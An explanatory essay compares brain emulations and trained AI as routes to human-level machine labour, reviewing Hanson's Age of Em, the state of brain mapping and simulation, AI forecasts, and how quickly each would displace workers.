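# Brain emulation or other AI as the first human-level machine labour: how the two scenarios compare

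## What are the two scenarios?

Two technologies could produce machines able to do nearly all human jobs. One is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a particular human brain and build a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain would. The other is artificial intelligence that doesn't copy any individual brain. People either write such AI as ordinary software or train it on large amounts of data, as with the language models behind today's chatbots. The economist Robin Hanson worked out the social consequences of emulation in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls a working brain emulation an "em". Hanson counts ems as a kind of AI, but from here on "AI" has its usual, narrower meaning, which excludes them.

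In the em-first scenario, brain emulations (ems) are the first machines able to do nearly all human jobs at or below human cost. In the AI-first scenario, AI is first. In either scenario, the other technology may still follow later. "Machine labour" means work done by ems or AI that substitutes for human workers.

### Emulation and imitation

A machine could act like a person without being an emulation of anyone. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) made the distinction researchers still use between a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, and an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causal process behind them. Formally, a brain has a state x that changes under inputs I by some rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs depend on that state. A second system simulates the brain if it gives nearly the same outputs when it starts from nearly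 the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if its own rule of change is also f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

No model of a brain is likely to pass that test strictly. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning tiny initial differences grow into large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. An em that met this standard would still diverge from its original over time, but only in ways the original might have changed anyway.

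*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could pick up the diarist's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A more powerful language model would not fix this, because a diary holds far less information than a brain and training cannot recover what the diarist never wrote down.

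It is less settled how much of the brain has to match. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. The emulation end of their scale also includes a complete connectome (a map of the neurons and the connections between them), many distinct cell types, connections that grow and disappear, and the chemical signals that adjust the activity of whole circuits. They stress that meeting such a list makes a model a candidate but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

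For an employer, the relevant test is whether an emulation can do a job. Sandberg and Bostrom rank degrees of success, from a parts list of the brain, through a model that behaves like a generic human, to one that is recognisably a particular individual. Above these they place an emulation that can fill a social role, for instance by performing every task in some normally human job. Two further criteria are whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original. An em economy needs emulations that can fill jobs, but it could function without an answer to the last two questions.

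### The three technologies

Hanson, in a talk also called *The Age of Em*, names what engineers would need:

- cheap, fast computers that run many calculations in parallel;
- scans of individual brains, fine enough in spatial and chemical detail to show which cells of which type connect to which others;
- a model of each type of brain cell, describing how it takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out.

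None of the three is good enough yet. Once they were, engineers would scan a brain, trace its cells and connections in the images, assign each cell the model for its type, and run the models together. If the scan and the models were accurate enough, the emulation would respond to inputs as the brain did. Connected to eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, real or virtual, it could hold a conversation. It would remember being the human up to the scan, so someone would have to convince it that it was the copy. The original human would probably be dead, since Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain. Laboratories already map animal brains destructively, by fixing the tissue chemically after death and cutting it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick.

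Hanson argues that engineers could copy a brain without fully understanding it, and he explains this with an analogy from computing. Suppose a company depends on a program that runs only on an old computer. Its engineers could watch the program, guess how it works, and write a new one that works the way they think the old one does. Or they could write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, so that the old program runs on it without anyone having to understand the program. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says that engineers emulating a brain would have to know how each cell type processes signals, but not why the whole arrangement produces thought.

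The analogy with computer emulation works up to a point. Someone who writes a computer emulator can ignore the electronics, because the machine's logical operations do not depend on the fine detail of its electric currents. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they assume that the brain has something similar at some level between atoms and the whole organ. For example, a simple rule might be able to replace the chemistry inside a synapse, the junction between two neurons. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts guessed that the necessary detail lies somewhere in the wide range between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track ion channels and the concentrations of chemicals in parts of each cell.

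The old computer also came with a manual, whereas neuroscientists have to work out for themselves how the brain operates. A wiring diagram alone is not enough, since the same connections are compatible with many different patterns of activity. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore list recording living brains as a core capability, alongside mapping and modelling. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise concede that emulation needs some understanding of function, if only to tell which data matter and whether the model works. The claim that nobody need understand the brain therefore applies only to its higher levels, because emulation demands a great deal of understanding at the level of cells.

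### *The Age of Em* and its assumptions

In his book, revised for the 2018 paperback, Hanson assumes that ems have become cheap and asks what the world would then be like. He sets aside the questions that earlier writers on emulation mostly asked: whether it was possible, whether an em would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. He goes through one field after another, from the physics of cooling to the economics of wages, applies the standard results, and moves on when a question gets hard. When he has to pick a number, he takes the most likely value or one simple enough to reason with. He describes a society already used to ems because he thinks transitions are harder to predict. He describes what would happen "if we did the least to avoid it", without recommending it.

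Hanson's em scenario depends heavily on several assumptions. He assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, so people make more ems whenever it is profitable. He grants that strict worldwide control of copying would change the outcome (a small population of ems could all be rich), but he doubts that governments could enforce it in time. He also assumes that ems are nearly opaque. Their owners can switch them on and off, copy them, erase them and change their speed, but can otherwise make only a limited set of tweaks. Nobody can, for example, combine one person's musical skill with another person's holiday memories. This restriction keeps ems psychologically human, which lets Hanson apply what social scientists know about humans.

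Finally, he assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so em labour will be in demand for a substantial period. Recent progress in AI has cast more doubt on this premise than on any other in the book.

In the summary of his book, Hanson wrote that the next era would probably arise from brain emulations ("ems"), sometime in the next century or so. He was less confident in the forecast as a whole. In the paperback's preface, which he reprinted in *Age of Em Paperback*, he gave at least a 5% chance that both something like ems would be the first human-level machines and his analysis of the aftermath would prove mostly right. Speaking to the podcast host Geoff Nielsen in *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* (2026), he still saw a substantial chance that ems come first, though he now fears that the em future will arrive later than he had hoped.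 He chose ems partly because they are the easiest kind of machine mind to predict. People know a lot about human brains and their inclinations, while the range of other possible AI is vast, and he thinks this is still true now that language models exist. As a result, the literature describes the em scenario in more detail, but this is no evidence that the scenario is more probable.

### Where today's AI fits

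In May 2015, a year before the book came out, Hanson sought funding to study AI in the same way. In his proposal, which accompanies George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, he distinguished three routes to human-level machines: emulation, a relatively steady accumulation of software tools, and a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. He proposed to study the second, assuming that AI would resemble familiar software in its costs and value, with many developers and no dominant one.

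Today's leading systems do not fit neatly into either of the non-emulation routes. Developers choose a fairly general network design, then use huge amounts of data and computing power to adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. Whether this supports Hanson's view is disputed in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review on the forum LessWrong, and in the comments below it. The review revisits a debate that began in 2008, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that one AI might improve itself very suddenly and Hanson doubted it.

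Some of the record favours accumulation. Many small improvements separate one model from the next, the models depend heavily on material that humans produced, and computing power has mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. Other parts of the record fit accumulation badly. Hanson had admired Cyc, a long-running project to enter knowledge into a computer by hand, and one commenter reads him as expecting each skill to need its own custom engineering. Instead, one simple design, the transformer, works for language, images and speech, and it improves as developers scale it up. Developers also tend to train each new model afresh and discard most of the old one, rather than accumulate software. Some commenters reply that models can share what they have learned, for instance when researchers average the internal numbers of two related networks. On balance, trained models combine the two scenarios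 in a way that Hanson's classification did not anticipate. Their economics look like accumulation, since rival firms sell a succession of better products, but their engineering looks closer to a breakthrough, since one general method produces so many of their abilities.

### What machine workers share, and where they differ

An em and a trained model are both computer files, and much of the economic argument depends only on that. Hanson points out that people can copy any such worker, store it, and send it around the world at the speed of light. With maintenance, it can in principle last forever. Copying matters most for labour. An employer can pay to train one worker and then run a million copies, and factories can make the hardware for more copies as fast as they make other machines. The same file also runs faster on faster hardware.

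Ems and other AI differ first in their psychology. An em starts with the memories, habits and motives of a known person. Hanson told Horgan that ems would inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" of human evolution, while programmers can write a program's desires into it explicitly. His description of programs fits hand-written software better than trained models, whose developers shape behaviour indirectly, through examples and feedback, and then have to test the result. A language model learns a great deal from human writing, but it learns from millions of writers and doesn't continue any one person's life.

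AI can also be redesigned far more freely. Its developers can change the network's structure, size or training data and retrain it, whereas an em's owner can make only the few tweaks Hanson lists. Trained networks can be very hard to interpret, so this advantage comes from being able to rebuild them rather than from understanding how they work.

AI well below human level can still be worth paying for, but a partial emulation can't do anyone's job. For this reason, Hanson expected in the George Mason University proposal that machines would replace most human labour more abruptly with emulations than with AI.

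### Objective and subjective time

Machine workers can run at different speeds, so the time they experience (subjective time) can differ from calendar time (objective time). Subjective time equals objective time multiplied by the worker's speed relative to a human. Hanson calls an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed a kilo-em. It experiences 1,000 months, or about 83 years, in one calendar month and completes an eight-hour working day in about 29 seconds. The same calculation gives the amount of work an AI does in a month, whether or not the AI experiences anything.

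Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, over a range from about a millionth of human speed to a million times it. A kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, would therefore cost about 1,000 times as much per calendar hour as an em at human speed, but about the same per hour of work. The extra money buys an earlier finish. An em who retires to 1% of its working speed would likewise need only 1% of the hardware budget.

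His best guess for the typical working em is the kilo-em, as a compromise between the drawbacks of running faster and slower. Humans react in about a tenth of a second, and a kilo-em in a ten-thousandth, during which light travels 30 kilometres. Two kilo-ems who want to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay must therefore stay within 15 kilometres of each other, because the signal has to go there and back. Faster ems would have to stay even closer together. Ems much slower than a kilo-em would find that their jobs had changed before their careers were over.

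## Which route is ahead, and why did some expect emulation first?

AI is far ahead. By 2026 AI models could draft most of a professional research report under human direction, but nobody had yet emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Ten years earlier the order was much less obvious. Hanson expected emulation first because AI, at its past rate of progress, seemed to need two to four centuries to reach human level, while emulation looked feasible within about a century.

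### The forecast from past progress

Hanson, who worked in AI research before becoming an economist, estimated in *AI Progress Estimate* that AI had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, at least in the parts of the field that deal with probability, which he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration. He thought progress over thirty years might even have slowed, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. He then asked other researchers who had spent twenty years in the field for their estimates.

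We can turn such an answer into a date by assuming that the field keeps up the same pace. If it covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20/f years, which is 200 years if f is 10% and 400 years if f is 5%.

Hanson asked veteran researchers about the last twenty years instead of asking them to predict a date. In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, he argued that people are consistently overconfident and give very different dates if the question changes slightly, for instance to when most people will lose their jobs. Veterans' views of the past are at least based on experience.

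He guessed that emulation would take roughly one century, compared with two to four centuries for AI built by the usual methods, though he didn't rely heavily on the date. The order mattered more to him, and he wrote that even if ems took many centuries, they would still arrive first.

The survey behind this was small and informal. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, researchers generally put their subfields' progress at less than 10%, and only one, in the slowest-moving subfield, reported acceleration. Yet AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that 44% of those who answered saw acceleration. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, which matters because dividing 20 by f only makes sense if the pace is steady.

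The estimate also depends heavily on who answers. AI Impacts applied the same calculation to a larger 2016 survey of AI researchers and got 36 years from all the responses, but 142 years from those who had spent at least twenty years in their subfield. Asking veterans, as Hanson did, roughly quadruples the estimate. Long experience may make someone a better judge of a field's pace, but it may also tie them to its older and slower parts. Answers from researchers who judged deep learning or machine learning as a whole, rather than a narrow subfield, implied 32 years. Two-thirds of all the 2016 respondents thought progress was speeding up.

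Growth in computing power is another problem for the extrapolation. Over the twenty years that Hanson's respondents were judging, the computing power AI researchers used grew about a thousandfold. One tally of their answers implies 372 years to human level. If "business as usual" continued for that long, computing power would grow a thousandfold in each of 18.6 more twenty-year periods, or about 10^56-fold in total. Accepting the forecast therefore means believing that AI would still fall short of humans with computers 10^50 times as powerful as those of 2012. If computing power could not grow that much, the past pace of progress could not continue either, and the extrapolation would lose its basis.

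### Many modules and no master insight

An extrapolation like this fails if somebody finds a shortcut. Hanson explained why he didn't expect one when he spoke in April 2016 with two staff members of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that was looking into the risks of advanced AI. According to its record of the discussion, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), Open Philanthropy saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as significant as deep learning, would solve most of the remaining problems. Hanson thought this very unlikely because the human brain appears to consist of many modules with different structures, and a single mental task may use many of them.

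The more modules a system has, the less any one improvement helps the whole. If a task draws equally on a hundred modules, perfecting one of them removes at most a hundredth of the shortfall. Hanson compared this to the economy, where few innovations are useful in every industry. Better software gave Google a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He judged how much a single insight usually achieves by the previous half-century of ordinary software. He also suspected that young AI researchers tended to think their problems were nearly solved.

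In a more careful version of their view, Open Philanthropy's staff found it more plausible that a few insights would let an AI quickly learn how to improve in many areas than that the insights would improve its performance directly. The finished system might be very complicated, but its complexity would come from a small set of learning algorithms.

This is much closer to what happened. A large language model contains a huge number of adjusted values, and may well contain something like Hanson's many modules. A general training method produced them from data, so nobody had to invent them one by one. Hanson could be right that intelligence is complicated but wrong about how long it takes to build, because his conclusion also assumes that people must build the complicated parts by hand.

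He had not changed his mind by the 2019 interview with AI Impacts. Deep learning had been spreading through industry for three years, but he said the current boom did not look different from earlier ones. He argued that most innovation consists of many small steps and that nobody knew how much research remained, so there was little reason to think the field was five years from human-level AI rather than, say, halfway there.

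### What Hanson's probabilities refer to

The apparent jump in Hanson's confidence in his forecast, from 5% to 80%, comes from comparing answers to different questions. In *The Age of Em* he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5% unconditionally. Both figures are lower bounds, but if read as plain estimates they would fit a chance of about one in six that the assumptions hold. The book is therefore a detailed study of a future that Hanson did not present as likely. The 5% in the paperback's preface is stricter, since it also requires that something like ems come first.

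Hanson later raised his unconditional estimate to 80% and offered to bet at even odds. His claim was roughly that, within some number of economic doublings after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, em work will for a time earn more than some share of world income, and that the book will be a useful guide during that time. He left the number of doublings and the share of income open, but added that the scenario would stay relevant even if ems earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared.

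Hanson's 80% claim does not require ems to come first. He had become more confident that ems could keep many jobs in competition with good AI, in which case an age of em might follow an age of AI. The figure is therefore not his probability for the em-first scenario.

### Emulation since the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap when whole brain emulation was largely theoretical. The only animal with a complete wiring map was the roundworm *C. elegans*, and researchers had spent about 15 years tracing that map by hand from images of several worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the capacity to record living neurons has since grown about a hundredfold, counting both the number of neurons and how often each one is sampled. Researchers have also mapped whole fly brains and run very crude simulations with as many neurons as a human brain.

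The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with figures from Max Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026). Schons, a physician, led the project that produced the 2025 report.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at the same time | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, in about ten maps | About half | Whole animal, with basic movement |
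| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Whole brain | Tens of thousands | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | Under 1 million | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80% of the brain | Mostly single circuits, such as eye control |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, or roughly 1% | Regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
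| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients | All 86 billion, with guessed wiring, at 1/120 of real speed |

Researchers had fully checked the tracing of only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells they identified in the human sample.

The worm is the obvious test of the idea that enough detail yields an emulation, because its wiring has been public since 1986 and a laptop could store the model. Volunteers and scientists in the OpenWorm project have worked on a full simulation since 2011. Their model simulates basic crawling, but it can't yet learn or follow a chemical trail to food as a real worm does. A more recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag path and some simple use of its senses.

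Two obstacles explain most of the delay. The worm is hard to record because its head can swing sideways by almost twice its own width every second and no current algorithm can follow all the shapes its body takes. Its wiring map also leaves out much of what its neurons do. One group stimulated neurons in the worm's head, measured the effect across more than 23,000 pairs, and found that the signals often took different routes from those the anatomy suggested. Neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside the synapses, and the worm's genes code for more than 300 small signalling proteins. Electrical measurements exist for only a few of its ion channels, so modellers borrow values from other species.

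The fly's brain is more complicated, but modelling it has given better results. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley built a model with the real wiring of all the neurons in a fly's brain and a very simple rule for each neuron. When they stimulated the model's taste neurons as sugar would, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The wiring alone evidently carries much information about function. But they silenced most of the virtual brain to get this result, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

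In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, and its chief executive said the company had uploaded a fly. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, gave the virtual fly's "behavior accuracy" as 91%. A rebuttal, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, explains how the system works. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. Software then reads a few hand-picked neurons that carry commands from brain to body and translates their activity into an instruction such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers that other researchers had already trained then move the legs, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle starts again.

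In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into movement, and Eon simulated none of them. Because the body could already walk and groom without the brain model, a short script ("if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk") would have produced nearly the same video. The demonstration therefore can't show whether the brain model was doing anything fly-like. Eon's own technical account described some of the links between brain and body as somewhat arbitrary, and much of the visual activity on screen as decoration.

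Readers of the rebuttal disagreed about how much accuracy an emulation needs. One argued that brains should tolerate simplified neurons, because they evolved in noisy conditions and artificial networks keep working after engineers prune them or add noise. Another answered that random errors tend to cancel but systematic ones don't, citing the way a minute amount of LSD changes the behaviour of a whole brain. Both points seem right as far as they go, so crude models may work surprisingly well, but a model could also pass every test and still fail in a situation where a missing signal matters.

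For labour, the lack of memory is a more basic gap. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that Eon's fly cannot form memories, because the model's connections do not change with experience. A human emulation with the same limitation could not learn a new task, or remember its instructions long enough to be much use to an employer.

Brain mapping has meanwhile kept advancing. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced that a complete map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus and other partners, had been published. It is the largest brain map so far, with 166,700 neurons according to Nexithon Technologies. It includes the nerve cord that Eon's demonstration lacked.

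### From a fly to a person

Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran 120 times slower than real time. But the researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Schons estimates that, with better hardware, 20,000 GPUs could run the simplest possible model of a human brain, though they would still spend most of their time moving data.

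At an assumed price of one dollar per GPU per hour, even that emulation would cost $20,000 an hour, about a thousand times what many human workers earn. The em-first scenario requires ems that work at or below human cost, so a first successful emulation would not bring it about. Better hardware or software would have to make emulation about a thousand times cheaper, and more than that if the simplest neuron models turn out to be too simple.

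The scarcest input for brain emulation is data about living brains. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons some 20 times a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. A whole mouse brain would need about 14 billion readings a second, and a human brain about 17 trillion. Light doesn't reach deep into tissue and electrodes damage it, so Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain infeasible for the foreseeable future.

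Dead tissue is easier to study because researchers can take as long as they like. The plan is therefore to collect wiring, molecular and activity data from the same small animals, learn from them how structure determines function, and apply that knowledge to large brains for which only the structure is available. Schons calls this approach speculative, and surprisingly little explored given how much depends on it.

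The cost of mapping has fallen quickly, partly because of AI. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mouse neurons are larger and more branched, and checking one by hand can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that a full mouse map would take up to 17 years and that human checking alone would cost $7–21 billion. Since then Google has released an AI tool that cuts human checking about eightyfold. Other groups have learned to swell brain tissue to twenty times its size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it. They can also label each neuron with its own combination of coloured proteins. Schons now thinks the whole mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million.

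His dates for emulation as a whole are later. He expects an accurate model of a fly or a fish larva in three to eight years if someone invests around $100 million. If that happens, he expects a convincing mouse model in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one in the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic and says the human date could easily slip by 20 to 50 years. The human budget looks optimistic even by his own arithmetic, since scaling up the cost of a mouse wiring map gives about $100 billion for the first human map alone.

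Schons also expects the first human emulation to be generic, built from many people's data and without any individual's memories or personality. Hanson's em economy, however, depends on copying particular people who are already good at their jobs. A generic brain might learn a job, as a child can, but somebody would first have to raise and train it. Starting an em economy would therefore take more advanced technology than the generic emulation Schons expects in the late 2040s.

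Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and fewer than 5,000 when neighbouring fields are included. New funding does arrive occasionally. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists would collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model trained to match a brain's activity would not necessarily copy anyone's wiring, so it might be a simulation rather than an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense.

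Better AI might shorten these timelines, just as it has already sped up neuron tracing. Schons doubts that it will similarly speed up the whole process, because the work has dozens of steps that must be done in order, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemical reactions allow.

### AI in late 2026

AI models already do skilled work. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that three language models did most of the drafting of *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their report for the research organisation RAND, while the human researchers directed the models, checked the facts and revised the text. They also warn that test scores are a poor guide to what AI can do, because models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release and some test questions have turned up in the models' training data.

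On this evidence, RAND could not have replaced its researchers with the models, which still needed people to direct and correct them. But no brain emulation could have attempted any part of the work.

Forecasters disagree about how long the rest will take. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, while Ege Erdil puts it around 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence as early as 2027, whereas Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Even Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

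Forecasts of human-level AI have generally moved to earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues found this shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. By early 2026, the markets and the computing-power models put their central estimates in the 2030s. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that they rely on most, the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, compared with 2164 in the previous survey.

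The 69-year gap between the answers to two similar questions supports Hanson's complaint about asking researchers for dates. Part of the gap may reflect a real delay, since employers can take a long time to adopt a machine that already works. But adoption alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Hanson's own method avoided this problem but still gave a worse answer.

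One survey covers both emulation and other AI, though it asked about consciousness, not work. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Participants judged brain simulations the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but thought the first digital mind would most likely be AI based on machine learning. The median participant gave a 20% chance of a digital mind by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

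These experts thought machine learning would probably produce the first digital minds, even though they were more confident that a brain simulation could be conscious. Presumably they expected AI to arrive well before brain simulation. Of those surveyed, 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to appear before artificial general intelligence (AI of broadly human ability). Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds likely or important, but it is less clear why that would favour one type of digital mind over the other.

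Almost any pairing of these dates puts AI first. Even the surveyed researchers' median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task is only about as late as Schons's earliest date for a human emulation, which would be generic and enormously expensive to run. Emulation comes first only if AI stalls for decades before it can do the remaining jobs, or if the survey's date of 2116 for full automation is more accurate than the other estimates.

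### Which premise failed

Hanson's argument depended on AI progress being slow and emulation being possible. The first premise has failed. At the pace he reported in 2012, AI would have covered only another 3.5–7% of the distance to human level by 2026. That is hard to reconcile with models that can draft most of a research organisation's report, which no software could have begun to do in 2012. His scenario also required AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. Human emulation is two decades away even on an optimistic view, so AI would have to stop improving almost at once to stay below halfway, if it hasn't passed that point already.

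Hanson still thinks there is a substantial chance that ems come first, and he gave his *Age of Em* talk again in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. A chance that large seems implausible unless something holds AI back for a generation, such as a ban, a collapse in investment, or human skills that AI can't learn through training. Hanson's many modules could still matter, because if the last few skills that jobs require each need their own solution, AI could do most work for a long time before it did nearly all of it.

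Nobody has yet tested the premise that engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. The premise assumes accurate models of each type of cell, which nobody has for the worm, so the poor results with the worm don't refute it. Those results do suggest that accurate models will require measuring far more chemistry than a wiring map contains. In the first fair test, researchers would map the wiring and cell types of a fly or a fish larva, build the model, and check whether it learns and behaves as the animal did in situations they had not used to build it.

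## How suddenly would human workers be replaced?

Brain emulations would probably replace most human workers within a few years of becoming cheap enough, whereas AI has so far taken over work one task at a time. The difference arises because an unfinished emulation is worth much less than unfinished AI. AI could still replace workers abruptly if the last abilities that jobs require arrive together.

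### What an unfinished machine is worth

A brain emulation with 90% of its details right might not produce any sensible behaviour, because the parts of a brain depend on one another. An unfinished emulation would therefore be worth little to an employer. For this reason, Hanson, in his 2015 proposal at George Mason University, expected an "especially jerky and disruptive" transition to emulations. Developers could work for decades without replacing any workers. Then the first accurate and affordable emulation could do a whole job, and its copies could do the same job everywhere.

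AI can be profitable long before it reaches human level. Drawing on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. Hanson thought the value of unfinished AI would also make the transition to AI labour easier to forecast.

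Hanson later argued more generally on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a new technology replaces an old one almost completely when its advantage is large compared with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. Measured by distance driven, asphalt has largely replaced gravel, but people still walk a great deal despite cars and trains. Mental work and software are both extremely varied, so people could keep some tasks long after computers do most of them. But an em could do whatever the person it copies could do, and on much better hardware. It would have a large advantage over people in nearly every job, so he expects ems to displace almost everyone "over a short period". He also expects cheap ems to take back many tasks that people had recently lost to software.

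### A numerical example

Suppose the first ems cost $1 million a year to run, and the cost halves every two years. An employer switches to an em once it costs less than a worker's annual pay. If C is the starting cost, w the pay and h the halving time in years, the switch comes after h × log₂(C/w) years. That is about six years for a job that pays $120,000 and about ten years for one that pays $30,000. If eight in ten jobs pay between those two amounts, ems become cheaper than people in 80% of jobs over a span of about four years.

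The length of this wave doesn't depend on what the first em costs. The higher salary is four times the lower one, so the cost has to halve twice, which takes four years. At $20,000 an hour, the rough cost of running the simplest human brain model on today's hardware, an em would cost $40 million for a 2,000-hour working year. Starting from that cost, ems would match the $120,000 salary about 11 years later than in the example, and the $30,000 salary four years after that. If the cost halved every four years instead of every two, the wave would last eight years.

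Suppose that AI takes over ten groups of tasks, each accounting for a tenth of all wages, and that it becomes good and cheap enough to do so after 2, 5, 9, 11, 16, 18, 23, 27, 30 and 36 years. No four-year period contains more than two of these dates, so people never lose more than a fifth of their original work in four years. Many workers would also lose part of a job before they lost all of it, and could move towards tasks that AI still did badly.

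Ems and AI would probably replace workers in different orders. While ems were expensive, employers would use them only in the best-paid jobs. In the example, ems reach a $500,000 job after two years and a $250,000 job after four. AI starts with the tasks that are easiest for it, which may well be done by junior staff.

### How AI could be abrupt, and ems gradual

The ten dates in the example are independent, but real ones might not be. If the last five groups of tasks all require the same missing ability, such as learning a job over several months, a single advance would open half of all work to AI at once.

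Firms might also become able to hire a complete AI worker. A company that uses AI for single tasks has to decide which ones to hand over, connect the software to its records and have staff check the results, all of which slows adoption. An AI that could do a whole job, including the checking, would require much less reorganisation. The employer would only have to compare its price with a salary, so the calculation for ems would apply to AI too. A changeover is sudden because the machine worker is complete when employers start to use it, whether or not it copies a brain.

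In the same Overcoming Bias post, Hanson accepts that AI might replace people quickly almost everywhere despite the variety of mental work, because computer hardware has long been improving fast for every kind of software while human brains aren't improving. His argument from variety is therefore weaker in the AI-first scenario, where AI competes with people, than it is for competition between AI and ems, which could use the same hardware.

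Ems could spread more slowly than the example suggests, because factories would have to build hardware for them. If factories could equip 10 million ems in the first year and doubled their output every year, they would not equip the billionth em until the seventh year, however little an em cost to run. Meanwhile, owners of ems could charge more than the running cost and would rent them to the employers who paid most. Manual jobs would also require robot bodies.

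A shortage of scans would probably matter less, because one good scan can supply any number of copies. If only a few hundred people agreed to a scan that would kill them, employers could retrain copies of those people for other occupations. A copy running at 1,000 times human speed could finish a three-year course in about 26 hours if the course didn't depend on slower people or equipment.

Regulation could slow either technology, for instance if governments reserved jobs in medicine or teaching for humans. Governments might have years of smaller changes to learn from before AI put most jobs at risk, but they might have to write the rules for ems while ems were already replacing workers in large numbers. These delays could turn four years into ten or more, but employers using ems would still be replacing whole workers, with little warning from earlier, partial versions.

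### Does progress come in big jumps?

Whether AI could gain its last abilities together depends partly on how much of innovation comes in a few big steps, which Hanson calls its "lumpiness". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he explained how lumpiness affects the warning people get. In his example, human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, it has a one in 200 chance of arriving next year. If it depends on many small discoveries, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, so it might take 10% more or less than 200 years but would not arrive next year.

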